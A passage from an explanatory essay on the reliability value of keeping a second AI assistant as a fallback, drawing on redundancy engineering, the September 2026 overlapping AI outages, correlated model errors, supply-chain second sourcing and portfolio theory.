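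Redundancy was still well worth having, and the satellite's transmitters outlasted the two-year goal. But if the two switches' combined failure probability had been above about 13%, the design would have been less reliable than a single tube. NASA warns that sensing and switching hardware can have this effect. Engineers can therefore answer Perrow by including the added parts in the calculation and making sure the crew or ground staff can test the spare before the mission starts.

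Faults can also hide in the connections between a main unit and its backup. NASA's *Redundancy Switching Analysis* (1995) reports many cases in which supposedly redundant systems failed to switch over. It estimates a roughly 10% chance that an initial design lacks true independence, and a single such defect can leave only one usable channel. NASA's remedy is to examine every credible failure of every part where the two units meet and check that none can block the switchover. Most people couldn't do this for two AI services, but they can limit the connections between them, for example by storing their own copies of documents instead of relying on A to transfer them to B.

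Laxity is harder to prevent by design. Suppose one careful checker catches 90% of errors. Two equally careful and independent checkers would catch 99%. But if each relaxes because the other is there, and catches only 65%, together they catch about 88%, fewer than one careful checker alone. *Redundancy and Reliability*, a short economics paper, uses a formal model to show that this kind of free-riding can make a more redundant system less reliable. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a security force, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. Both studies use models, so they show that the effect is possible but not how common it is.

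Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agrees with Sagan that guards differ from redundant technical components because they affect each other's performance. A second assistant, like a spare transmitter tube, doesn't make the first perform worse, but it can change how the user behaves. Someone who asks the second assistant to check the first one's work may stop reading that work themselves. Someone with a fallback may also leave a tax return until the last evening. If the first assistant then fails, the second will need three hours to do what the first would have done in one.

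## Independence: when channels fail together

The figure of 0.37 days a year without a channel holds only if A's and B's failures are independent, meaning that the chance of both failing on the same day is the product of their separate chances. B is down on 5% of all days. If its failures are independent of A's, it is also down on 5% of the days when A is down, which are the only days when the person needs B.

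A common-cause failure occurs when several channels fail from one shared cause, such as a power cut that stops both a household's router and its desktop computer. A shared login can also be the cause, and users can easily spot it because they type it in. But customers of two AI companies would normally have no way of knowing whether both companies rent computers in the same building.

### The beta-factor model

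The simplest standard way to allow for shared causes is the beta-factor model, which the engineer Karl Fleming proposed in the 1970s for nuclear reactors. In this model, a fraction β of a component's failures come from causes that stop all similar components at once, and the rest come from causes that stop that component alone. If two identical components each fail with probability Q, the probability that both fail is about βQ + ((1 − β)Q)².

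When Q is small, the first term dominates. With Q at 2% and β at only 5%, both components are down 0.14% of the time, more than three times the 0.04% that independence predicts. Such values of β are ordinary, and IEC 61508, an international standard for safety equipment, uses 1% to 10% for duplicated sensors.

A and B are not identical, so it is easier to state the shared cause directly. Suppose one cause stops both channels on 0.5% of days, nearly two days a year, while their overall availabilities stay at 98% and 95%. Separate faults then stop A on about 1.5% of days and B on about 4.5%, and these coincide on about 0.07% of days (0.015 × 0.045). With the shared 0.5% added, both channels are down on about 0.57% of days, nearly six times the 0.1% expected if they failed independently. In the model's terms, β is 25% for A and 10% for B.

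The table compares this case with two others. In one, B's maker fixes every fault except the shared one. In the other, the person replaces B with fallback C, which does the same eight things but fails one day in five, independently of A.

| Fallback | Its availability | Shared cause with A | Days a year with no channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 95% | none | 0.37 |
| B | 95% | 0.5% of days | 2.1 |
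| B, perfected | 99.5% | 0.5% of days | 1.8 |
| C | 80% | none | 1.5 |

C has a much lower availability figure than B, but when B shares a cause of failure with A, C leaves the person with nothing on fewer days, even if B's maker has perfected B. The ordinary B is now missing on 28% of the days when A is missing, so any unconnected fallback that works more than about 72% of the time would beat it.

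B loses only about a quarter of its value, even though the time both channels are down increases sixfold. B still covers about 5.2 of the 7.3 days a year when A is down, instead of 6.9, so it is worth about 152 units a year instead of 201. A fallback that shares some causes of failure with the main channel may well be worth keeping.

The right value of β is hard to find. Power plant operators have decades of failure records for pumps and valves, but AI services are young, joint failures are rare, and companies often describe the cause of an outage in a few words. Outsiders can work out little even from the best-documented joint failure so far.

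### The outages of 3 September 2026

ChatGPT, Claude and SpaceXAI's Grok all had trouble on the same Thursday morning. The table uses California time, and news reports and status pages differ by a few minutes on some of the times.

| Service | Trouble began | Trouble ended | Company's stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6:26 | 9:16 | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok | about 6:30 | about 10:07 | An outage at a computing centre in Memphis |
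| ChatGPT and Codex | 7:43 | 8:17, with more errors later | A routing error |

Anthropic first investigated errors in three models, according to a copy of its status log, Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026). Fifteen minutes later it had identified the cause, and by 6:50 its list of models with errors had grown to seven, including some older versions. A user who switched from the newest Claude to an older one then might have gained nothing. By 8:25 only two models still had raised error rates.

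Grok was down for three hours and 37 minutes. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI apologised to users and to its "impacted compute partners", but did not name the partners or explain what had gone wrong in Memphis.

OpenAI's trouble started more than an hour after the others'. The company said a routing error began at 7:43 and that it applied a fix at about 8:17, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). Its status page later recorded another period of errors. Pulsetic's copy of that record, *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026), shows an incident open from 7:58 to 9:55.

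How long all three services had problems at once depends on which of OpenAI's problems that morning one counts. Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, calculated an overlap of 93 minutes, which matches the time from 7:43 to 9:16 and so appears to treat ChatGPT as impaired throughout. Counting only the routing error gives 34 minutes. Some people may still have been able to use at least one of the three during the overlap, because Anthropic and OpenAI both reported raised error rates, not a complete stop. Users of Google's Gemini also complained that morning, but Google had not confirmed a widespread outage.

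Some organisations lost two providers at once. Duke University's IT department handled the Claude and OpenAI faults as a single incident, and the notices in Duke OIT's *AI* (2026) show that Claude came back first. Anyone there who kept one as a fallback for the other may have had neither for part of the morning.

The evidence did not support people's first suspicion, that the cause was a cloud or networking company all three might use. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* found that Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud had reported no downtime that day. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, told the publication its services were operating normally.

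The Memphis site is a better candidate, at least for Claude and Grok. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to use all the computing capacity at SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, which has more than 300 megawatts of power and over 220,000 Nvidia chips, according to Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*. Colossus 1 is in Memphis (Ji, *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*). By June the lease covered about 325,000 chips across Colossus 1 and its successor, Colossus II, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

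Anthropic was therefore a compute partner of SpaceX. Its outage began within minutes of Grok's, and Anthropic blamed an infrastructure issue. A fault in Memphis that hit both services would explain the timing and the stated cause. But this is an inference, because Anthropic has not said that the issue was in Memphis, and SpaceXAI has not said which partners it meant.

Claude also recovered about 50 minutes before Grok, which could mean that the outages had separate causes, but could equally mean that Anthropic moved work away from Memphis. The company has built software that spreads its work across several cloud providers and types of chip (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). With such software, losing one site would cause errors for some users until the other sites took over the load, much like what Claude's users saw.

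The Memphis theory does not explain OpenAI's outage, which began 77 minutes after Claude's and which the company attributed to its own routing. No public evidence has established a common cause for all three outages.

The timing alone is weak evidence of a shared fault. At the September uptime rates, with ChatGPT down 0.36% of the time and the Claude app 0.6%, independent outages would overlap for about 11 minutes a year. A 34-minute overlap in one morning is three years' worth, but chance could produce one such morning every three years or so. Outages may also bunch in working hours, when demand is high and engineers are changing things, which would make overlaps more common without any shared fault. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called it unusual for all three to go down at once, but that doesn't rule out coincidence.

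Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro that when providers leave the cause of an outage unclear, businesses can't assess how concentrated their dependencies are or how likely the outage is to recur. Individuals have the same problem. Claude and Grok may be nearly independent if they failed at the same time by coincidence, but if a problem in Memphis took down both, they share a serious cause of failure and are poor backups for each other.

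### When users move to the next service

Separate companies with separate equipment can still fail together if one outage causes the next. Suppose three services of equal size each run at 70% of capacity. One stops, and its users split evenly between the other two. Each remaining service faces demand equal to 105% of its capacity and starts to fail as well. If all three had been running at 60%, the remaining two would have reached 90% and kept working.

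In practice only some users have an account elsewhere, so the extra load is smaller, but it can still overload a small provider. Suppose a small provider has a tenth of a large one's demand and again runs at 70% of capacity. If the large provider fails and only 5% of its demand moves across, the small provider's load rises by half, to 105% of capacity. A small rival may therefore be a reliable fallback only when few people need it.

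Automatic retries make this worse. Software that receives an error often resends the request, so one task can turn into three or four requests just when the service has the least spare capacity.

Some users of X suggested that people leaving Claude and Grok overloaded ChatGPT on 3 September. Info-Tech Research Group's *Overlapping AI outages expose an enterprise resilience gap* raises the same possibility, including that retries may have added to the load, but acknowledges that the outages may have been unrelated. The order of events fits, but OpenAI's explanation doesn't require people to have switched, because a routing error can cause an overload without any new users. On 14 July 2026, for example, OpenAI made a routing change that accidentally sent web traffic to a smaller part of its capacity, and some ChatGPT users got errors for about 40 minutes. Nobody has published traffic figures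 that would settle what happened in September.

B's past availability is little evidence that it will cope when A fails and A's users switch to it, because nearly all of that record comes from days when A was working. A program on the person's own laptop and the person's own skill don't carry this risk, since nobody else uses them. A human helper is somewhere in between, because a neighbour who knows tax law may get calls from the whole street on the same evening.

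### Unavailable or wrong

Two channels can have independent outages and still make the same mistakes. For example, two AI services running on different continents might both misread the same clause in a lease. Conversely, two models behind one login both become unavailable when the login fails, but each may catch errors that the other makes.

A plausible wrong answer from A, unlike an outage, doesn't prompt the person to switch to B. At best the person uses B to check it, and the check works only if B tends to be right when A is wrong.

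In the 1970s and 1980s, some software engineers proposed multiversion programming, in which separate teams write the same program and the computer takes a vote among the results. Their case depended on the hope that separately written programs would fail independently.

Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They all worked from the same specification without co-operating. Knight and Leveson accepted each version only after it passed 200 trial cases, then ran the accepted versions through a million random tests.

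The 27 programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 of the million tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with only about 126 expected if failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed.

Supporters of multiversion programming objected that the experiment was not a fair test because the students who wrote the programs did not follow a strict development method. The result still showed that these programs did not fail independently, and it removed the main justification for assuming without evidence that others would.

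A second version can still help when failures are not independent. If one version failed a test, another picked at random failed the same test only about 2% of the time. In a follow-up analysis, Knight and Leveson grouped the versions in threes and took the majority answer. This cut failures by a factor of about 19, though independence would have given a factor of more than 600.

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) explains that programmers who never meet might fail on the same inputs because some inputs are hard for everyone. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on input x. The chance that one version fails on a random input is the average of θ. The chance that two separately written versions both fail on it is the average of θ², which equals the square of the average plus the variance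 of θ. Joint failures are therefore more common than they would be if versions failed independently, unless every input is equally hard.

Suppose 90% of a person's questions are easy, and no assistant gets them wrong. On the other 10%, each assistant is wrong a tenth of the time, independently of the others. Each is then wrong on 1% of all questions. If their errors were independent across all questions, two assistants would both be wrong on 0.01% of them. The true figure is ten times as high, 0.1%, because the same questions are hard for both, even though neither has copied from the other.

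Littlewood and Miller later extended the theory to versions built by different methods. Problems that are hard for one method may be easy for another, in which case joint failures can be rarer than they would be if the versions failed independently. This favours a fallback that works differently from the main channel. For example, a bookkeeper who works by hand probably makes more arithmetic mistakes than an AI app, but is less likely to invent an invoice.

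### Shared errors in language models

Language models share more sources of error than the students' programs did. Their developers train them on much of the same text, use similar designs and sometimes train one model on another's output.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured agreement among more than 350 models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, using results from two public leaderboards and a job-applicant screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, random wrong answers would match a third of the time.

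Models from the same company, or with the same design, had more similar errors. Larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. This makes it harder to get an independent second opinion, because the best alternative to an excellent assistant is probably another excellent one, whose mistakes are especially likely to overlap with the first's. But accurate models make fewer mistakes, so the total number of shared errors can still be lower.

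A 2026 forecasting study compared language models on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. At 0.78, the middle of that range, averaging the forecasts of two equally good and unbiased models reduces the average squared error by about 11%, compared with 50% if their errors were uncorrelated. Averaging an unlimited number of models with this correlation would reduce it by only 22%.

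These figures are easy to overinterpret. Suppose two forecasters each know that an event has exactly a 70% chance of happening, and both say so. Measured as the gap between forecast and outcome, both errors are 30 percentage points if the event happens and 70 if it doesn't, so they match perfectly even though neither forecaster has made a mistake. Some of the correlation between forecasting models' errors must arise this way, because nobody can foresee everything.

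*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes a general version of this objection. To show that models agree too much, researchers need a baseline for how much independent models would agree, and the paper argues that no baseline is neutral. Models look highly dependent if the baseline ignores how difficult the questions are, but much of the excess agreement can disappear once it accounts for difficulty. The result also depends on which questions and which other models are included.

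In the example of easy and hard questions, whether the two assistants fail independently depends on the baseline, and both answers are correct. If the baseline gives every question the same 1% risk of error, the assistants are wrong together ten times as often as independent assistants would be. When the baseline separates easy questions from hard ones, their errors are exactly independent.

The objection is a sound criticism of claims about cause, since high agreement doesn't by itself prove that models have absorbed the same flaws from the same data. It matters less to a person using two assistants, A and B, who needs to know how often B is wrong when A is. In the example, that is 10% of the time, regardless of the baseline. But the person needs the figure for the kinds of questions they ask, and results from a leaderboard of exam questions may not predict how often both assistants are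 wrong about tax forms.

The cause of shared errors still affects how the person should respond to them. If two models are both wrong because they learned the same falsehood, a model trained on different material would help. If they are both wrong because the question is hard, a third model probably won't help much, and the person should try a different kind of source, such as an official who can see the file.

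### Seven layers to check

Two channels can look separate at one level and share a component at another, so a person has to check independence at several layers.

| Layer | Example of a cause that affects both channels |
|---|---|
| Model | Two apps send requests to the same model |
| Data | Two models learned the same error from the same text |
| Computing site | Two providers rent space in one data centre |
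| Network | One fault blocks traffic to both services |
| Payment | One expired bank card ends both subscriptions |
| Law | One regulator's order covers both services |
| Owner | One company sets the terms or prices for both |

The outages of 3 September included a confirmed failure at the model layer. Cursor, a coding tool made by another company, had errors for two hours and 14 minutes because requests to five Anthropic models were failing, according to Cursor's status updates as recorded by Pingoru (2026). A programmer who kept Cursor as a fallback for Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool, would have had to select another provider's model in Cursor.

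Two channels can be independent at a given layer on one day and not on another. On 21 July 2026, a database fault at OpenAI stopped some people from logging in to ChatGPT for two periods of about 22 and 10 minutes. People who were already logged in could keep using it, and answers through the API were not directly affected. Someone locked out of ChatGPT could therefore have used another company's app that ran on OpenAI's models as a fallback.

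Two days later the same app might not have worked. A network maintenance failure at one of OpenAI's suppliers caused errors in ChatGPT, Codex and the API between 7:44 a.m. and 2:26 p.m. Service had recovered by 11:16 a.m., but then the supplier's automatic protection against attacks disrupted the network again.

Shared laws are harder to avoid than shared equipment. Italy's 2023 order named only ChatGPT, so a rival service could legally have stayed open. But a general rule on privacy or exports could stop several providers on the same day. Using two providers in different countries offers some protection, unless the user's own government bans both.

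Ownership is the most tangled layer. Forlini reports from Anthropic's stock-market filing that Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply the company with computing capacity, compete with it, have invested in it and buy its products. In the filing, Anthropic warns that these suppliers could put their own needs first. Someone who uses Claude and keeps Gemini as a fallback therefore has two providers but depends on Google to some extent for both.

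SpaceX is in a similar position because it makes Grok and leases computing capacity to Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors note that it has also signed a merger agreement with Cursor. When the lease began, either side could end it on 90 days' notice, according to a SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026). Under the amended terms, neither side can give that notice before January 2027 on one agreement and March 2027 on the other. After those dates, SpaceX, a competitor, could withdraw part of Claude's computing capacity on 90 days' notice.

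Claude would probably stay available if Anthropic lost this capacity, since Anthropic has other suppliers, but users could face lower usage limits. Anthropic doubled some of those limits when it announced the deal.

Anthropic's range of suppliers shows why independence is hard to achieve. Using many suppliers makes Claude less likely to fail altogether, because no single site runs all of it. But it also means that Claude shares a supplier with almost any other service that runs on Amazon's, Google's, Microsoft's or SpaceX's computers. Users are usually still better off, since a shared supplier that handles only a fifth of a service's work is less dangerous than one that handles all of it.

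Most people can't find out which data centre handles their requests, and it may change from hour to hour. They can more easily choose a fallback that avoids whole layers. A language model that runs on a laptop needs no data centre, network connection or subscription while it is in use, and no provider can switch it off remotely. But it was probably trained on much of the same text as A, so it protects against outages and withdrawals much better than against shared errors.

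## Second sources: what supply chains teach

Manufacturers have to decide how many suppliers to use for each part. In single sourcing, a firm buys the part from one supplier. In dual sourcing, it regularly buys from two. In contingent sourcing, it buys from one and switches to another only after a disruption. Dual sourcing is a form of active redundancy, and contingent sourcing is a form of standby redundancy.

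Firms with two suppliers often favour one of them. *Real-time large-scale supplier order assignments across two-tiers of a supply chain* (2022) describes a manufacturer that prefers to split its orders 70:30, because an even split costs more. The company wants to keep operating when one supplier stops and to prevent any supplier from gaining a monopoly over a part. In a model of supply networks, Birge, Capponi and Chen found that single sourcing benefits a firm only if the supplier is unlikely to default.

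A second supplier is of limited use if it has no spare capacity. In autumn 2004, the United States had two suppliers of flu vaccine, and bacterial contamination ruined 46 million doses from one of them, Chiron. Most states had to ration the vaccine. Canada, with a much smaller population, relied on more suppliers and had no such problem, according to Chopra, Reinhardt and Mohan.

Suppose a firm splits its orders evenly between two suppliers, each down 2% of the time, and neither can produce more than usual. Each outage stops half as much supply as it would with a single supplier, but outages happen about twice as often, so the firm's average shortfall is still 2%. The same is true of a person who uses one assistant for work files and another for household files, if neither assistant can take over the other's tasks.

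### Tomlin's model

In *On the Value of Mitigation and Contingency Strategies*, Tomlin (2006) modelled a firm that sells one product and has two possible suppliers, one cheap but unreliable and the other reliable but more expensive. The firm can hold extra stock, buy from the reliable supplier all the time, or accept that it will sometimes have nothing to sell. If the reliable supplier can raise its output at short notice, the firm can also switch to it during a disruption.

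In the simplest case, the cheap supplier has unlimited capacity and the reliable one can't raise its output. Tomlin proved that a firm interested only in average profit should then choose a single strategy rather than a mix. The best strategy depends on how much of the time the cheap supplier works and how long its disruptions last.

An invented example shows why the length of a stoppage matters. A firm needs 100 parts a day. The cheap supplier charges $10.00 a part and the reliable one $10.20. Each missing part costs the firm $30 in lost profit, and storing a part for a year costs $2. The cheap supplier is down for an average of seven days a year, either as seven separate days each year or as one 70-day stoppage every ten years. The table shows the average cost per year of each strategy.

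| Strategy | Seven one-day losses a year | One 70-day loss every ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the losses | $21,000 | $21,000 |
| Store enough parts to cover a loss | $200 | $14,000 |
| Always buy from the reliable supplier | $7,300 | $7,300 |
| Switch after a loss begins, with a three-day delay | $21,000 | about $1,000 |

The firm can refill a small store after each short loss, so a stock of 100 parts covers all seven losses in a year. To get through the long stoppage, it has to store 7,000 parts for years. The reliable supplier costs the same in both cases. This fits Tomlin's finding that, for the same overall uptime, buying from the reliable supplier becomes more attractive relative to holding stock as disruptions become rarer and longer.

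Switching looks excellent against the long loss in the example, but Tomlin's results are less favourable. Contingent switching is often part of the best strategy and can cut costs a great deal, but advance measures tend to beat it when disruptions are rare. The example favours switching because it assumes that the reliable supplier can take on the whole order after three days and charges nothing for staying ready. A firm that has to pay for reserved capacity, or can get only some of what it needs, would benefit less. Tomlin also found that a firm may do best by combining stock with some purchases from the reliable supplier if the cheap supplier's capacity is limited or the firm is risk-averse.

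A person can't store much of what an AI assistant produces. They can write a letter early, but they can't collect answers to questions that haven't come up yet, so B is the remaining option. Suppose B takes three days to get going because the person has to move files and learn how to use it. It then doesn't help with seven one-day losses. In a 70-day loss it covers 67 days, each worth 29 units more than having nothing, or about 194 units a year averaged over the decade.

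The long loss also does more harm for the same number of days. Seven separate days without A do almost no harm to someone who can put off every task for a week, but in a 70-day loss they would have overdue work on 63 days.

### Two factory fires

Toyota's experience in 1997 is good evidence that a firm can do without a second supplier and trust that it could find one in an emergency. On 1 February, a fire at a factory of Aisin Seiki, one of Toyota's closest suppliers, destroyed almost all the equipment for making P-valves, which control the pressure on a car's rear brakes. The valve was the size of a cigarette packet and cost at most 1,400 yen, but Toyota used it in nearly all its vehicles and bought it only from Aisin. *Self-Organization and Clustered Control in the Toyota Group* (Nishiguchi and Beaudet, 1997) reports that only two or three days' stock was on hand.

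Nearly all of Toyota's plants closed on 4 and 5 February. By then more than 60 other firms were preparing to make the valves, including a sewing-machine manufacturer that had never made car parts. Koritsu Sangyo, a small supplier to Aisin, finished a prototype on 3 February and began volume production the next day. The first Toyota plant reopened on 6 February, and by 10 February the group was building 13,000 to 14,000 vehicles a day, compared with the 15,500 it had planned. A week later, Aisin was still making less than a tenth of the valves.

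The rescue was fast but expensive. Toyota lost production of about 70,000 vehicles. It said that overtime had made up for most of them, but Nishiguchi and Beaudet considered losses of 20 to 30 billion yen unavoidable.

Several conditions made improvisation possible. Aisin shared its drawings, handed out drills and raw materials saved from the fire, and inspected the finished valves. The other firms already owned general-purpose machines that could do the work, though slowly. The valve was a mature product with few trade secrets. The firms also knew each other well enough to start before agreeing on payment. Many had strong reasons to help, since they lost money every day Toyota stayed shut and hoped for its future orders. Even so, many firms declined because they lacked suitable equipment or skills.

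Someone who loses an AI assistant has some of these advantages. Rival assistants are general-purpose tools, and opening an account with one takes minutes, far less work than learning to make a brake valve. But an AI company is unlikely to give its model to a rival as Aisin gave out its drawings, so the replacement may handle the same instructions differently. One subscriber also can't expect 60 firms to work double shifts to help. Waiting to find a replacement until it is needed is therefore a reasonable plan if only one provider is lost and good rivals are taking new customers, but a poor one if the same event affects the rivals or the person can't afford them.

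Other customers may also get to the replacement first. In March 2000, lightning started a fire at a Philips chip plant in New Mexico. The fire lasted about ten minutes but shut the plant for weeks, according to Grey and Shi in *Enterprise Risk Management A Value Chain Perspective*. The plant was the only source of chips that Nokia and Ericsson needed for their mobile phones, and the two companies together took 40% of its output.

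Word spread quickly among Nokia's managers, who already had a crisis plan. Nokia found other suppliers, worked with Philips to make chips at its other plants, and lost no phone production. Walker and Wilson recount that the Ericsson technician who received the news did not tell supervisors until early April. By then Nokia had secured much of the spare capacity. Ericsson officials put the company's lost revenue at $400 million or more.

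Since Nokia was both quicker and better prepared, the comparison can't show which mattered more. But both companies depended on the same plant, so counting suppliers before the fire would not have predicted the difference between them.

### Time to recover and time to survive

*Identifying Risks and Mitigating Disruptions in the Automotive Supply Chain* (Simchi-Levi, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015) uses two measures to study such dependencies at Ford. Time to recover is how long a supplier's site or process takes to return to full function after a disruption. Time to survive is how long the whole system can run without losing performance while that site or process is down. If the time to survive is longer than the time to recover, the disruption does not reduce performance. For P-valves, Toyota's time to survive was two or three days, while Aisin took about two months to return to nearly full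 production. The improvised valves filled most of that gap.

Ford's analysts simulated the loss of each supplier site in turn and calculated the damage, assuming that Ford responded as well as it could. They did not need to estimate any probabilities until they knew which disruptions would be serious. The same approach is useful for AI withdrawals, because nobody can give a reliable probability for them. A person can work out what six months without A would do and then decide whether even a small chance of it is too much.

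In one analysis of 4,534 sites, 2,773 could fail without affecting Ford's vehicle production, while the failure of any of 408 others would have a very high impact. The amount Ford spent at a site was a poor guide to the damage its failure would cause. One serious exposure was a sensor that purchasing staff had given little attention because it was so cheap. Similarly, a $20 subscription can be a small item in a firm's budget even if half the firm's work depends on it.

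Carmakers ran into this problem again in autumn 2025 with Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company in the Netherlands that makes simple, cheap chips. The Dutch government took control of key decisions at the company, and China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, which finished most of its chips. Honda had to cut production in North America. China began to allow exemptions in November. The factories could make chips the whole time, so nobody could have predicted the disruption from their record of technical reliability.

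The table below applies the two measures to an invented small firm with one AI provider. If the provider withdraws its service, that service never recovers, so the time to recover is the time the firm needs to get a replacement working, which is ten days in this example.

| Task | Time to survive | Harm from a three-hour outage | Harm from a sudden withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering customers | 1 hour | 2 hours | Almost 10 days |
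| Sending invoices | 5 days | None | 5 days |
| Preparing annual accounts | 60 days | None | None |

Simchi-Levi and colleagues warn that suppliers may be too optimistic about how fast they can recover. The firm's ten-day estimate could be too low for the same reason. If the replacement takes 15 days, the delay to invoices doubles to ten days, but the annual accounts are still safe. The firm should therefore check its estimate most carefully for tasks with a short time to survive. With 60 days' notice, the firm could finish the move before losing access and avoid all the harm in the last column.

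Switching to B cuts performance at once from 100 units a day to 30, so by the strict definition it does not extend a person's time to survive. But if the person needs only 25 units a day, B removes the deadline for finding a replacement.

### How an unused fallback limits the price

The manufacturer with the 70:30 split used two suppliers partly to avoid a monopoly. B can give a person similar protection if it comes from a different seller, unlike the cheaper model that GitHub withdrew when it changed its prices.

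Suppose A costs p_A a day and B costs p_B. After paying, the person is left with 100 − p_A by using A, or 30 − p_B by using B. It makes sense to stay with A as long as

100 − p_A ≥ 30 − p_B, which means p_A ≤ 70 + p_B.

The person will therefore pay at most 70 more for A than for B. Without B, they would pay up to 99 for A. If B is free, that limit falls to 70, as in the earlier example of a price rise. If B costs 10, the limit is 80, only 19 lower than without B. If B costs 29 or more, it doesn't affect the limit, because buying B would leave the person no better off than having neither.

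The person gets this benefit even without using B. If A's provider would otherwise charge 99, a free B saves the person up to 29 units a day, or about 10,600 a year. By comparison, B saves at most about 64 units a year in ordinary outages at the uptime Claude's app had in September 2026.

The actual saving is probably far smaller. No provider knows exactly what its service is worth to each customer, and if several assistants are about as good as A, competition may already keep the price well below 70. B protects against high prices mainly when A has no close rival.

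Providers also tend to charge many customers the same price, so one person's fallback has little effect on the price. Suppose 100 people each value A at 100, and serving them costs the provider nothing. If 20 of them have a free B, the provider can charge 99, lose those 20 and earn 7,920 a day. Charging just under 70 would keep everyone but earn only about 7,000. If 40 people have B, charging 99 earns only 5,940, so the provider earns more at the lower price, which the 60 people without a fallback also get. In this example, the lower price becomes more profitable once about 30% of customers have B.

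The effort of switching weakens this protection. If moving to B takes effort worth 290 units, that adds 29 units a day for a person who needs an assistant for only ten more days, and the limit on A's price returns to 99. For someone who expects to use an assistant for a year, the same effort adds less than one unit a day.

### What a second source costs

After the fire, unconfirmed reports suggested that Toyota would continue to buy almost all its P-valves from Aisin. Large orders let Aisin make the valves cheaply and charge Toyota less. A Toyota manager had conceded that using a single source with almost no stock was a calculated risk, according to *Toyota Manages Quick Recovery from Fire*. However, Toyota admitted that it had not included fire in the calculation. An AI user can face a similar trade-off if one large plan costs less than two smaller ones with the same total allowance.

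A second source also takes work to integrate. A firm has to connect the second AI service to its own systems, test it on real tasks and repeat some of those tests when either model changes. The firm does most of this work even if it never needs the service.

Dividing orders can also weaken the relationship with each supplier. Tuck School of Business' *Strengthening the Weakest Link* discusses the chip company Altera's argument that an exclusive supplier improves faster. Some evidence suggests that close relationships also help firms recover from interruptions. In *Recovering Global Supply Chains from Sourcing Interruptions*, Jain, Girotra and Netessine used more than 2.5 million US import records to estimate how quickly firms' supplies recovered. A one-standard-deviation decrease in supplier diversification was associated with 16% faster recovery, and an equal-sized increase in the use of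 long-term relationships with 20% faster recovery.

These are associations, and firms may diversify because they buy goods whose supply is hard to restore. Recovery speed also doesn't measure the size of the initial loss. A firm with two suppliers might take longer to get back to normal but lose only half its supply in the meantime. The result is still a reason to consider how much each new supplier would help in a crisis before adding it.

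An ordinary subscriber has little of the personal relationship that Toyota had with Aisin. Over time, the subscriber mostly builds up past conversations, saved instructions and a knowledge of how the assistant behaves. Someone who splits work between two assistants builds up less of this with each.

Finally, a second provider is another party to trust. If each provider has a 1% chance per year of leaking a customer's bank statements, and the risks are independent, giving the statements to both raises the chance of a leak to almost 2%. The customer can avoid the extra risk by withholding private documents from B until A fails, but B will then take longer to become useful.

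## Portfolio reasoning: when a weaker channel earns its keep

Investors face a similar choice when they decide whether to hold an asset that earns less on average than the best one available. An investor who cares only about the average should never hold it. Markowitz (1952), in *Portfolio Selection*, rejected that rule because, under it, no diversified portfolio is better than every undiversified one, yet sensible people diversify. The paper proposed judging a portfolio by both its expected return and its variance, the average squared distance of the return from its expected value.

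### When a lower return deserves a share

Suppose an investor puts a share w of a portfolio into asset B and the rest into asset A. The expected returns are μ_A and μ_B, the variances are σ_A² and σ_B², and σ_AB is the covariance, which is larger the more the two returns move together. Then

expected return = (1 − w)μ_A + wμ_B

variance = (1 − w)²σ_A² + 2w(1 − w)σ_AB + w²σ_B².

A common way to weigh the two is to score each portfolio by its expected return minus γ/2 times its variance, where γ is the investor's risk aversion. Start with everything in A and move a tiny share w into B. The expected return falls by w(μ_A − μ_B). The variance falls by about 2w(σ_A² − σ_AB), because terms in w² are negligible when w is tiny. The score therefore rises if

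μ_A − μ_B < γ(σ_A² − σ_AB).

An investor who holds only asset A gains by adding a little of asset B if A's expected return exceeds B's by less than the investor's risk aversion times the difference between A's variance and the covariance of A and B. B's own variance affects this condition only through the covariance, so even a volatile asset can be worth a small share.

For example, let A return 8% a year and B 5%, each with a standard deviation of 20%, and let γ be 3. If the two are uncorrelated, the right-hand side is 3 × 0.04, or 12 percentage points, which is far more than the three-point difference in returns, and the best share for B is 37.5%. If their correlation is 0.8, the right-hand side falls to 2.4 points and the best share for B is zero.

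### The correlation floor

A portfolio of sixty railway companies is less well diversified than one of the same size spread over several industries, as Markowitz pointed out, because firms in one industry tend to do badly together. Suppose an investor divides money equally among n assets, each with variance σ², and every pair has correlation ρ. The portfolio's variance adds up n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, each with weight 1/n²:

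variance = (1/n²)[nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n.

Adding assets shrinks only the second term, so the portfolio's variance cannot fall below the first, ρσ². The table gives this variance as a percentage of one asset's.

| Number of assets | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 65% | 90% |
| 10 | 10% | 37% | 82% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 30% | 80% |

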